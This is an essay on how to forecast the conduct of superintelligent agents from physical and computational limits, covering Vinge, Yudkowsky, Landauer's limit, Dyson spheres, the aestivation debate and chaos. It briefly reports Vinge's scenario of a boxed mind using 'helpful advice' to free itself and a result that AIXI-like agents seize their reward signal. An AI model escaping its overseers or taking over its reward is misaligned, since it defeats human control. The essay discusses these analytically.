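# Forecasting superintelligent agents without data: which constraints to assume and when to drop them

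## What can be predicted about an agent nobody has observed

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The performance criterion follows Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The goal criterion excludes machines that only answer questions, however well. No superintelligent agent exists yet, but people forecast what one would do because waiting for a record of its behaviour would mean planning for it only after it had arrived.

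These forecasts concern an agent's conduct, such as what it acquires, spends and trades, and whether it expands or waits. An agent doesn't do everything it can. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its neighbour's cities, but it almost never does. Showing that a superintelligent agent could do something therefore doesn't establish that it will, though many bad forecasts assume that it does.

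A forecaster who can't observe an agent's behavior has to reason from constraints, which rule out some behavior and make other behavior unlikely. A default assumption is a constraint that the forecaster assumes holds until the evidence against it is strong enough. Hard constraints are limits set by well-tested physical law or mathematical proof, such as the conservation of energy. Soft constraints are regularities, such as competition between firms or the cost of experiments, that hold only under conditions that may fail.

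A soft constraint can look hard until someone finds an exception. Biologists measured how the parts of a bacterial cell grow with its volume and calculated that at about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres, ribosomes, which make proteins, would fill the whole cell. This implied an upper limit on the size of bacteria. Bacteria of the genus *Thiomargarita* exceed that limit because some 98% of their volume is storage space that needs very little new protein. The calculation was right about ordinary bacteria, but it relied on an unstated assumption that cells don't have this much storage space.

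### What "absence of data" means

Nobody has a record of how any superintelligent agent behaves, though forecasters may know a great deal about other agents. They can use what they know about another agent to predict a superintelligent one only by assuming that the two are alike in some respect, and they have to name that respect.

Humans have left by far the richest record of how agents behave, but they are one species with one basic brain design and a fairly narrow range of ability. They tire, die and cannot copy themselves. When historians find that conquerors overreach or that rich families lose their drive, the pattern may hold for agents in general or only for people. Facts about a task are more likely to apply to a new kind of agent than facts about the people who have done it. For example, a bridge of a given design needs the same amount of steel whoever draws the plans.

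Firms look more promising, since they already do things that no single person can. In the online discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman agents had in effect arrived long ago. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more prior processing than one person could do. That's a fair point about what firms can produce, but a firm still consists of people, who want wages, quit, and misunderstand one another, and it relies on courts to enforce its contracts. Much of what economists know about firms concerns how they cope with these facts.

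A biologist can expect a newly discovered animal to protect its food and its life, because its ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce. An artificial agent would be produced by design or training instead. It might end up with similar habits, but its origin doesn't guarantee them.

Present AI systems are the closest we have to such an agent. By late November 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) had counted three marked jumps in the abilities of language models and coding agents within a year. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 51.4% on AutomationBench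 (figures collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

These systems are strong but uneven, and they fall short of the definition. Evidence about them also goes out of date quickly. Willison found coding agents too unreliable for daily use until November 2025, when a new model usually produced the right result. A forecast based on how coding agents behaved that October would have been wrong by Christmas, after a single new generation of the same product, and the difference between current agents and a superintelligent one is much larger.

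### The case that nothing can be predicted

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known argument that forecasting must fail for superintelligent agents. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As his first evidence, he cited science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" within a few decades.

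This rests on an analogy with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations much faster than humans do would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. Speed alone would give only what he called weak superhumanity, since a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and he thought it was the better basis for guesses about the future.

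In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney used the animal analogy to argue that insects get quite a lot right about people, at the level of detail that matters to an insect. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and the rule works because humans do sometimes try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches do well around people without understanding human thought. By the same reasoning, people could get some simple things right about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything else. But the comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound, because the butterflies' rule works only where humans resemble the large animals that butterflies already avoided. It doesn't protect them from insecticide. Partial predictions about a new agent likewise depend on features it shares with familiar ones, and they fail without warning where those features are missing.

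Vinge also weakened his claim when others questioned it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by the economist Robin Hanson, reports that thirteen people commented on the claim and Vinge replied. In the open discussion that followed, Vinge said only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances, which is a much weaker claim than that they would be unknowable. Even his 1993 essay predicts how a superhuman mind would behave. It argues that a mind thinking a million times faster than its jailers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

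Vinge argued by analogy, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if its final goals are known. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition no person is that smart, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

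The proof applies only to predicting all of the agent's future moves, not some of them. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will deliver checkmate when it is one move away, without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. *On Controllability of AI* acknowledges that statistical prediction may still do better than chance.

### The chess reply, and what it takes for granted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that we can sometimes predict the outcome of an agent's actions even when we can't predict the actions themselves. In his example, a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov, then world champion, play a lesser grandmaster. The observer can't predict either player's next move, and would make the same poor guess for both, but can still say who will probably win. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player means making this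 prediction about the result, which could turn out to be wrong.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and he knows nothing else, he can give each of them 5%. A second, hypothetical machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The observer's predictions for the next move are the same for both machines, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because only Deep Blue picks moves for their effect on the result.

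An unexpected move shows the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move x. If the observer expected x and Deep Blue plays z, he learns that EU[z] > EU[x]. Deep Blue has probably found an advantage he missed, so he should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same unlikely move, the random draw has probably produced a bad one, and his chances improve. A table of probabilities for each move therefore leaves out something the observer knows. He could close this gap by following every line of play to its end, but that would take unlimited computing power, which nobody has.

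Some limits on an agent hold even when its moves can't be predicted. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. That limit would not hold for a superintelligent agent, which by assumption acts in the wider world. Its limits have to be ones that no action can overcome, and physical law is the obvious place to look for them.

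The chess reply depends on two features of chess. One is that both players start with equal pieces. If the stronger player started without a queen and rooks, we would be much less confident that they would win, because what an agent can achieve depends on the resources it has.

The other, more serious gap is the agent's goal. We know that Deep Blue plays to win because its programmers built it to. If they had built it to lose as quickly as possible, its moves would be just as hard to guess, and an observer who predicted that it would win would be wrong. Nobody can infer a superintelligent agent's goal from the rules of a game. A mistake about the goal also matters more when the agent is more capable, because a capable agent will reach the outcome the forecaster failed to consider.

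An agent's means can be easier to guess than its ends. Arbital gives the example of someone who finds a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that the cables carried energy efficiently, and that some intelligence had wanted them to, without knowing what the energy was for. Steve Omohundro relies on the same idea when he argues that agents with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources, tendencies he calls "drives". But the person in the example has a machine to look at. A forecaster has to argue from the usefulness of energy alone, and so needs to state any assumptions about the agent's goals explicitly.

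### Sorting the constraints

One existing classification, which starts from the question of why living things are the way they are, sorts constraints on agents into three classes. The first is persistence. An agent must keep a boundary between itself and its surroundings while letting in enough food and information. The second is natural selection, which operates wherever the members of a population differ in heritable traits that affect survival and reproduction. The third is reason. An agent that compares options and predicts their consequences is subject to rules of consistency that hold whatever the physical world is like. For instance, the physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that degrees of plausibility must obey the rules of probability if they are to be real numbers, fit common sense and stay consistent with one another.

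These classes meet some of a forecaster's needs better than others. Persistence brings in physical law, because anything that maintains itself must take in energy and use some of it for upkeep. Physical law in turn brings in scarcity, which means that using a resource for one purpose leaves less of it for others. Reason accounts for some of the limits on an agent's knowledge and computation, and for the fit between its choices and its goals, but not for the goals themselves. The scheme has no class for facts about the agent's surroundings, such as how much energy or matter is within reach. It was meant to explain which kinds of agent appear, whereas a forecaster needs to predict what a given agent will do once it has appeared.

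The classification is directly useful for thinking about selection. In the history of life, things that persist came first, then selection among them, and much later reason, in a few of the results. Engineers building an agent from scratch could make one that reasons superbly but has no ancestors that competed for anything, so its intelligence is not evidence that it wants to survive and reproduce as evolved creatures do. Whether selection acts on such agents depends on whether there is a population of them that varies and gets copied.

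### The order of work

A forecast of superintelligent conduct can go through the constraints in this order:

1. State the forecast: which agent, which conduct, over what period, and whether the claim is a limit, a tendency or a specific act.
2. Fix the physical limits, with the help of exploratory engineering, the study of what known physical law would allow someone to build.
3. Add the limits on what the agent can know and compute.
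4. Draw up its budget: the resources it can reach and the uses that compete for them.
5. Write down what the forecast assumes about its goals.
6. Decide whether selection applies.
7. Consider departures last. A departure is a decision to treat one of the default assumptions as false, and it needs evidence that bears on agents and situations unlike those already observed.

The firmest constraints come early because the later steps have to stay within them. Exceptions to those constraints come last, since a forecaster who starts with exceptions can reach any conclusion.

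People skip the first step most often. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) likewise classify predictions before judging them, and they test their scheme on five well-known cases, including Omohundro's paper. For predictions about conduct, the specificity of the claim matters most. Vinge's and Yampolskiy's arguments apply most strongly to predictions of specific acts, less to predictions of tendencies, and hardly at all to predictions of limits.

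The forecast that a superintelligence "would grab all the energy it could" can't be tested, because whatever the agent took would count as all it could take. A testable version predicts a tendency with a number and a date: within twenty years of becoming a singleton (a single agent or order that faces no effective competitor), a superintelligent agent whose final goal calls for as much computation as possible will draw more power than all of humanity drew in 2026. A forecaster could also predict a limit, such as that the agent never gets more energy out of its sources than they contain, or a specific act, such as that it builds solar collectors inside the orbit of Mercury. The prediction about solar collectors should get little weight, since a better engineer than we are may well find a better place for them.

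Each constraint now applies to something specific. The power must come from a physical source and end up as waste heat. Designing and testing the plant takes time, possibly more than twenty years. Metal used for power stations can't also be used for computers, so the agent has to give up some computing early to have more later. The goal is stated explicitly, so critics can challenge it. They might argue, for example, that an agent that needs only a small, fixed amount of computation could stop building in the first year. The scenario assumes there is no competition, though selection could return if the agent spreads copies of itself that come to differ. Anyone who expects the agent to get its energy from unknown physics is proposing an exception to a hard constraint and needs evidence for it.

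## Setting the outer limits from physical law

The physicist Richard Feynman used this method for finding physical limits in 1959, when he pointed out that the known laws of physics would let someone write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. No laboratory could do it at the time, but no physical law prevented it, because even letters that small would each contain plenty of atoms. Eric Drexler, who studied the design of molecular machines, later called this kind of work exploratory engineering.

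Muehlhauser and Hibbard, in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, collect several cases where this approach succeeded. Rocket theorists worked out what physical law implied for spaceflight before Sputnik. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and couldn't do several years before anyone built one. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. These examples are all successes. Engineers also worked out, in the 1950s and 1960s, how to drive a spacecraft with nuclear bombs, but nobody has flown one.

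In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) quotes his 1966 explanation that he was offering an "existence proof", for which "crude and clumsy methods" were good enough. The conclusion still stands if someone finds a better method. A sound design on paper therefore sets a lower bound on what a superintelligent agent could do, since an agent far better at engineering than we are could at least copy it. Physical law sets the upper bound, and the agent's own inventions would fall somewhere in between. These bounds don't establish when something will be built, or that anyone will want to build it.

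Muehlhauser and Hibbard extend the method from machines to minds, where it is less reliable. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every possible action in every computable universe, gives simpler universes more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so they consider only versions that need finite computation. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several agents of this type would take control of their own reward signal, much as rats did in the 1950s when they could press a lever wired to the reward circuits of their brains. But nobody knows whether a future agent will resemble AIXI, whereas Feynman knew that a pin consists of atoms. Physical law applies to an agent of any design, but results about AIXI may not, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that these models might not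 lead to useful designs.

### Energy, heat and erased bits

Conservation of energy is the simplest limit. Over any period, an agent can use no more energy than it had stored at the start plus whatever flowed in. No reactor can extract more than E = mc² from fuel of mass m, which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram.

The second law of thermodynamics limits how much of the energy an agent can turn into work. Total entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, never falls. A heat engine that runs between a source at temperature T_h and a colder sink at T_c can therefore turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work, and it must release the rest to the sink. For heat from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, and a sink at 300 K, the maximum is 95%. That work also becomes heat when the agent uses it for computing. An agent that captures a star's whole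 output must therefore radiate the same amount of energy in the long run, and astronomers already search for this kind of waste heat in the infrared.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 what the second law means for computers. Take a bit of memory that might hold either 0 or 1, and reset it to 0 whatever it held. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. If they are at temperature T, the heat that goes into them is at least

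E = kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

Nobody could test Landauer's principle for about fifty years because the amounts of heat are so small. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) measured the heat given off by erasing a one-bit memory, which consisted of a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. The average heat fell as they erased the bit more slowly, and it levelled off at the predicted minimum of kT ln 2. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) reports the same minimum from a different kind of trap.

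Landauer's figure of kT ln 2 is exact for a bit with two equal states, but erasing a bit whose states differ in size can take less work on average. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes such a memory, in which a particle has more room in one state than in the other. This doesn't violate the second law, because a particle that moves into the larger state gains entropy, which reduces the work needed.

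It matters more to a forecaster that the experiments approached the minimum only by erasing slowly, and that fast, practical erasure uses many orders of magnitude more energy. *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024) calculates that extra quantum hardware could replace the extra time, but this result is theoretical.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to its starting state. In principle, it has to spend energy only on setting up the input and writing the output. So anyone who uses Landauer's limit to cap how much an agent can think will set the cap too low, and the error grows with the share of thinking the agent does reversibly. The agent would still have to erase some information, because errors occur and correcting them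 uses up clean memory.

Quantum mechanics and relativity supply two further bounds. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a system with energy E needs at least a time t = πħ/2E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits the entropy, and so the information, of a system with energy E inside a sphere of radius R:

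S ≤ 2πkER/ħc

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations a second and store about 10³¹ bits. The first figure follows from the Margolus-Levitin formula if all of the kilogram's energy (mc²) goes into computing. Reaching it would require converting the whole kilogram into radiation and confining it to that volume. These bounds rule out infinite speed and memory, but few forecasts come near them.

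### What the Sun could pay for

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If an agent captured all of that power and used it to erase bits at 300 K, at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, it could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

Present computing looks tiny by comparison. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates that machine learning worldwide ran at between 2 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² floating-point operations a second in 2024. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI models perform in bulk, and Sharma assumes that real hardware performs about 10¹² of them per joule. Sharma also warns that these operations aren't equivalent to bit erasures, since each one involves many single-bit changes.

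*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a realistic design loses about N log N bits of information in one operation on numbers of N-bit precision. With 16-bit numbers and base-2 logarithms, this gives a rough conversion of 64 erasures per operation, which the two lower rows of this table use.

| Energy supply and efficiency | Floating-point operations a second |
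|---|---|
| Machine learning worldwide, 2024 (Sharma) | 2 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² |
| All of humanity's present energy use, today's hardware (Sharma) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| All of humanity's present energy use, Landauer's limit at 300 K | 1 × 10³² |
| The Sun's whole output, Landauer's limit at 300 K | 2 × 10⁴⁵ |

If humanity gave its entire present energy supply to computing, it could do about ten billion times as much machine learning as it does now before reaching Landauer's limit. Sharma concludes that "physical capacity is not what binds", and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this size "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Over the next decade or two, an agent that wants more computation will run short of chips and power stations long before it reaches the thermodynamic limit, so we can't use that limit to settle any dispute about what the agent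 would do in that time.

It does rule out growth that never ends. Going from 10²² operations a second to 2 × 10⁴⁵ takes about 77 doublings. An agent whose computing doubled every year would use up the Sun within a human lifetime, and one that doubled every six months would do it in under forty years. Other stars wouldn't postpone the end for long. Light speed keeps the volume an agent can reach growing no faster than the cube of time, and any steady doubling overtakes a cube. A forecast of exponential growth therefore has an end date even if the forecaster never mentions one. (Reversible computing would move the date, by an amount nobody can estimate well.)

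### Where light speed binds

No message travels faster than light, which covers about 3 × 10⁸ metres a second. Earth's orbit is about 3 × 10¹¹ metres across, so a signal needs about 17 minutes to cross it. This limit would affect a physically large agent as soon as it began operating.

If an agent spread its hardware all the way around Earth's orbit, an ordinary processor running a billion steps a second would take a trillion steps while one message crossed. When something went wrong on one side, a reply from the other would take at least 33 minutes. Any decision needed sooner would have to be made locally, with information already nearby. Greater intelligence can't shorten this delay. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that an agent this large will either leave most decisions to its parts or be slow, and that it would have to stay small to avoid both.

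How much communication delay limits an agent depends on its goal. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) considers a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If the civilisation wants many separate pleasant lives, each region can produce them independently, but if the whole system must update before each step, it can take very few steps. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) contrasts a computer built around a star with the human brain, which has little energy but keeps all its parts close together.

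An agent could shrink to cut the delay, but then it has trouble getting rid of its heat. A sphere of radius R that radiates a power P settles at the temperature

T = (P / 4πσR²)^¼

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. For the Sun's output and a sphere at Earth's distance, T is about 390 K. At a tenth of that distance it is about 1,250 K. The crossing time falls from 1,000 seconds to 100, and each erasure costs about three times as much. The formula gives the terms of the trade but doesn't pick the best size, which depends on how much the agent values quick decisions over total computation.

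Experts have disagreed about the best size for a Dyson sphere used for computing. Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020) suggested that computing might favour larger, colder spheres, because they extract more work from starlight and use less energy for each erasure. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, used similar reasoning to arrive at a cold "blackbox" that encloses a whole galaxy. In 2023 Wright reworked the thermodynamics and found that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. He also found little or no gain from nesting cooler shells around hotter ones, a design that earlier writers had considered obvious.

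### The forecast that advanced agents will sleep

Sandberg and colleagues drew a bolder forecast from the same laws, arguing that advanced civilisations would gather resources, go dormant, and wait for the universe to get colder. They called this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as an answer to Fermi's question of why we see no aliens. Because they treat each civilisation as a singleton, the argument also applies to a superintelligent agent without effective rivals.

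They assume that nearly every goal benefits from more computation, so that the agent wants as much as it can get over its whole future. It can do much of that work reversibly, but correcting errors and making fresh memory both require erasures, at kT ln 2 each. Refrigerating the computer below the temperature of its surroundings doesn't help, they say, because refrigeration uses energy too. The coldest surroundings that it can find everywhere are the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 K. As the universe expands, the temperature of this glow falls as

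T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht)

where T₀ is its present value and H is the long-run rate of expansion. After about 1.4 trillion years it reaches 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and radiation from the universe's own horizon stops it from falling further. Dividing 2.7 by 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ gives the claimed gain. A joule spent then buys about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as a joule spent today.

On those numbers, using energy now looks extremely wasteful. The mass of the Earth alone, used after the universe has finished cooling, would allow more computation than the whole observable universe would if used today. An agent would still have a reason to start computing eventually, because the background temperature has a minimum and waiting gains nothing once it is reached.

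Sandberg and colleagues list several things that would reduce the gain. A computer heats itself, and even one watt spread over a supercluster would keep the temperature near 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects replace heat as the main limit on storing bits reliably, so further cooling helps less. An agent that woke at that point, after about 270 billion years, would still get nearly 300 million times as much computation from each joule as it would now. The forecast also depends on assumptions from outside physics, among them that early civilisations exist, can coordinate internally, and can hold their territory while they sleep.

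Bennett, whose work on reversible computing the argument uses, replied with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They accept Landauer's principle and agree that the universe is cooling, but they dispute where the heat has to go.

The first step is to identify what an agent uses up when it erases bits. Energy is conserved, so the limiting resource is negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. Erasing a bit moves one bit of entropy out of the memory and into a system that is below its maximum. At any temperature, it takes one bit of negentropy to erase one bit.

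The requirement of kT ln 2 of energy per bit applies when the body receiving the entropy already has as much entropy as its energy allows. The background radiation is in this state, so it can take more entropy only if it also gets more energy. The colder it is, the less energy each bit needs. Bennett and colleagues built a simple model in which Sandberg's conclusion is correct. The model contains a memory, an eraser, the cooling background, and a store that can supply a great deal of work but can't absorb entropy. The entropy can then go only into the background, so an agent does best to wait until the background is cold.

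But the actual universe has plenty of other places. Take two lumps of matter, one hot and one cold. A heat engine between them can drive the eraser, which pushes the memory's entropy into the colder lump, and this can go on until both lumps reach the same temperature. The number of bits that the agent can erase in this way is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy that the lumps start with and S_max is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the background doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The agent gets the same number of erasures today as it would from the same two lumps in a trillion years. At present the matter of the universe is very far from a single even temperature, so an agent could work for a very long time before it needed the background at all.

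Waiting would pay only after the agent had used up all these differences, when its matter had settled at one temperature T_R and only the contrast with the background was left. For matter with a fixed heat capacity C and a background at T, the number of erasures is then

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

With matter at 300 K, the second bracket is about 94 when the background is at 3 K and about 992 when the background is at 0.3 K. An agent that begins at 3 K cools its matter to 3 K, and the matter then cools with the background and yields almost nothing more. So at this late stage the patient agent does better, as Sandberg and colleagues said.

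Even then, the agent could wall off some of the background radiation and treat it as one more lump, putting entropy there in a way it could later undo. Bennett and colleagues arrive at nearly the opposite of the forecast they set out to check. They conclude that until the agent controls and has exhausted all the matter it can reach, it has no reason to wait. The cooling of the universe gives it another reason to take hold of matter early, even cold and inert matter, because such matter makes good walls.

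Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* distinguishes starting late from running slowly. The negentropy a logic operation uses is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it, so an agent that wants the most computation may well run slowly, but it should still start as soon as it can.

The objection defeats the claim that an agent gains by waiting now. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the gain would ever appear, because their model omits the limits of insulation, the finite size of atoms and the thinning of radiation as space expands. Commenters in a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* doubted the forecast even if its physics was right. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its lifetime, which is trivial beside a factor of 10³⁰. But that is still an enormous amount of energy,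 and an agent that wanted as much computation as possible would have good reason to collect it, with equipment that we could probably see.

The mistake in this exchange was an unstated assumption about which T belongs in kT ln 2. Three able people missed it, although nobody disputed a physical law. The best protection is to write down what physical thing each symbol in a formula refers to. Here T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat, and the agent has some choice about what that is.

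### Difficulties that look like laws, and possibilities that look like predictions

Forecasters often mistake an engineering difficulty for a law. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expect computer hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within fifteen years, partly because of "well-known laws of semiconductor physics". An ordinary transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, because heat spreads out the energies of the electrons that must cross its barrier. This is a real limit on transistors that work this way, but Sanders himself spent years studying ways around it, including magnetic, photonic and reversible computing, and negative-capacitance transistors.

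All of those alternatives may disappoint, and the forecast about fifteen years of hardware may turn out right. But that would be because engineers found the alternatives too hard or too expensive, so the forecast is a soft constraint and shouldn't be treated like Landauer's limit when forecasting a superintelligent agent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimate that the brain is about 100,000 times more energy-efficient than the hardware of 2023. If so, the brain is an existence proof in Dyson's sense. A limit is a hard constraint only if it would still hold for a machine that worked on a completely different principle.

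The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever physics permits will happen. Dyson's rule in 1966 was that one technological society in a million might feel driven to do anything physically possible, however big or crazy. This is a reasonable rule for searching a galaxy full of civilisations, because the search needs only one that does such a thing. But a forecast about a single agent covers only one case, and on Dyson's figure the chance could be one in a million.

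Physical law supports only a conditional forecast about the Sun. If a superintelligent agent encloses it, the agent will get no more than 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and will give it all off again as heat. That power could supply 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, but this doesn't show that an agent will enclose the Sun. Wright notes that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance would take roughly an Earth's mass of material. Whether an agent would use a planet's worth of material this way depends on what it wants to compute and what else it could do with the planet.

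The earlier forecast that a singleton would draw more power within twenty years than humanity drew in 2026 is far more modest. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. The limits in this section give no reason to doubt that an agent could get that much.

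## Limits on what a superintelligent agent can know and compute

An agent with all the energy it wants could still lack the knowledge to use it well. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the state of everything in the universe, and could do the calculations, so that nothing would be uncertain to it. Many forecasters implicitly assume that a superintelligent agent would be close to this. A real agent would have to work with imperfect measurements and finite computing power, and without the many facts that nobody has recorded.

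### The pinball calculation

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially with time. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, used pinball to show how chaos affects a player of any intelligence. His simplified machine has three round disks in a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The ball moves without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

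Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is round, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each further bounce multiplies the error by five, so an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss the disk altogether. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the player never had the missing information.

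Better instruments don't help much either. Measuring ten times as precisely adds only about 1.4 bounces (ln 10 / ln 5). Reducing the error from a thousandth of a millimetre to the size of an atom, a ten-thousandfold improvement, raises the limit from about 6 bounces to about 12.

Heninger treats 12 bounces as a limit in principle, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This limit is too strict for a real pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle allows an initial error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives about 22 bounces. But his argument still holds, because making the initial error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

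In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that some abilities have a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. A superintelligence would have no advantage over us at tic-tac-toe, because we already play it perfectly, and little at predicting where a ball will go after many bounces, because nobody can do it. They also write that, beyond about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

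Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable. For example, we know how often it rains in April, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next April. But the statistics can also become unpredictable if they drift chaotically. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. This is much less certain, because although single neurons can behave chaotically, nobody has shown how far this affects what a person does.

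### From prediction to control

Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a forum post of Heninger's calculation, mostly accepted the arithmetic but rejected his inference that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Professional pinball players do very well. As Heninger himself describes, they catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the board. According to one reply, they can go for days without losing a ball.

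A good planner likewise picks plans that don't depend on details nobody can know. For example, a government can prepare for hurricanes by ending subsidies for houses on the coast, even if it doesn't know where a hurricane will land in 2040.

The calculation also assumes that the player never touches the ball after launching it. Suppose instead that a camera locates the ball to within 0.01 mm and a magnet can nudge it after every bounce. Each bounce increases the error to 0.05 mm, and the magnet corrects it before the next one. The ball can keep bouncing for as long as the equipment works, even though nobody can predict 12 bounces ahead without the equipment.

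In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating paths, such as that of a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks. The controller observes the system to find one of these paths, waits until the system comes close to it, and then makes adjustments that hold it there. These adjustments can be tiny because the system amplifies them as readily as it amplifies errors. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists physical systems in which the method worked, including a laser, a chemical reaction, a vibrating magnetic ribbon and a loop of convecting fluid. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft in orbit.

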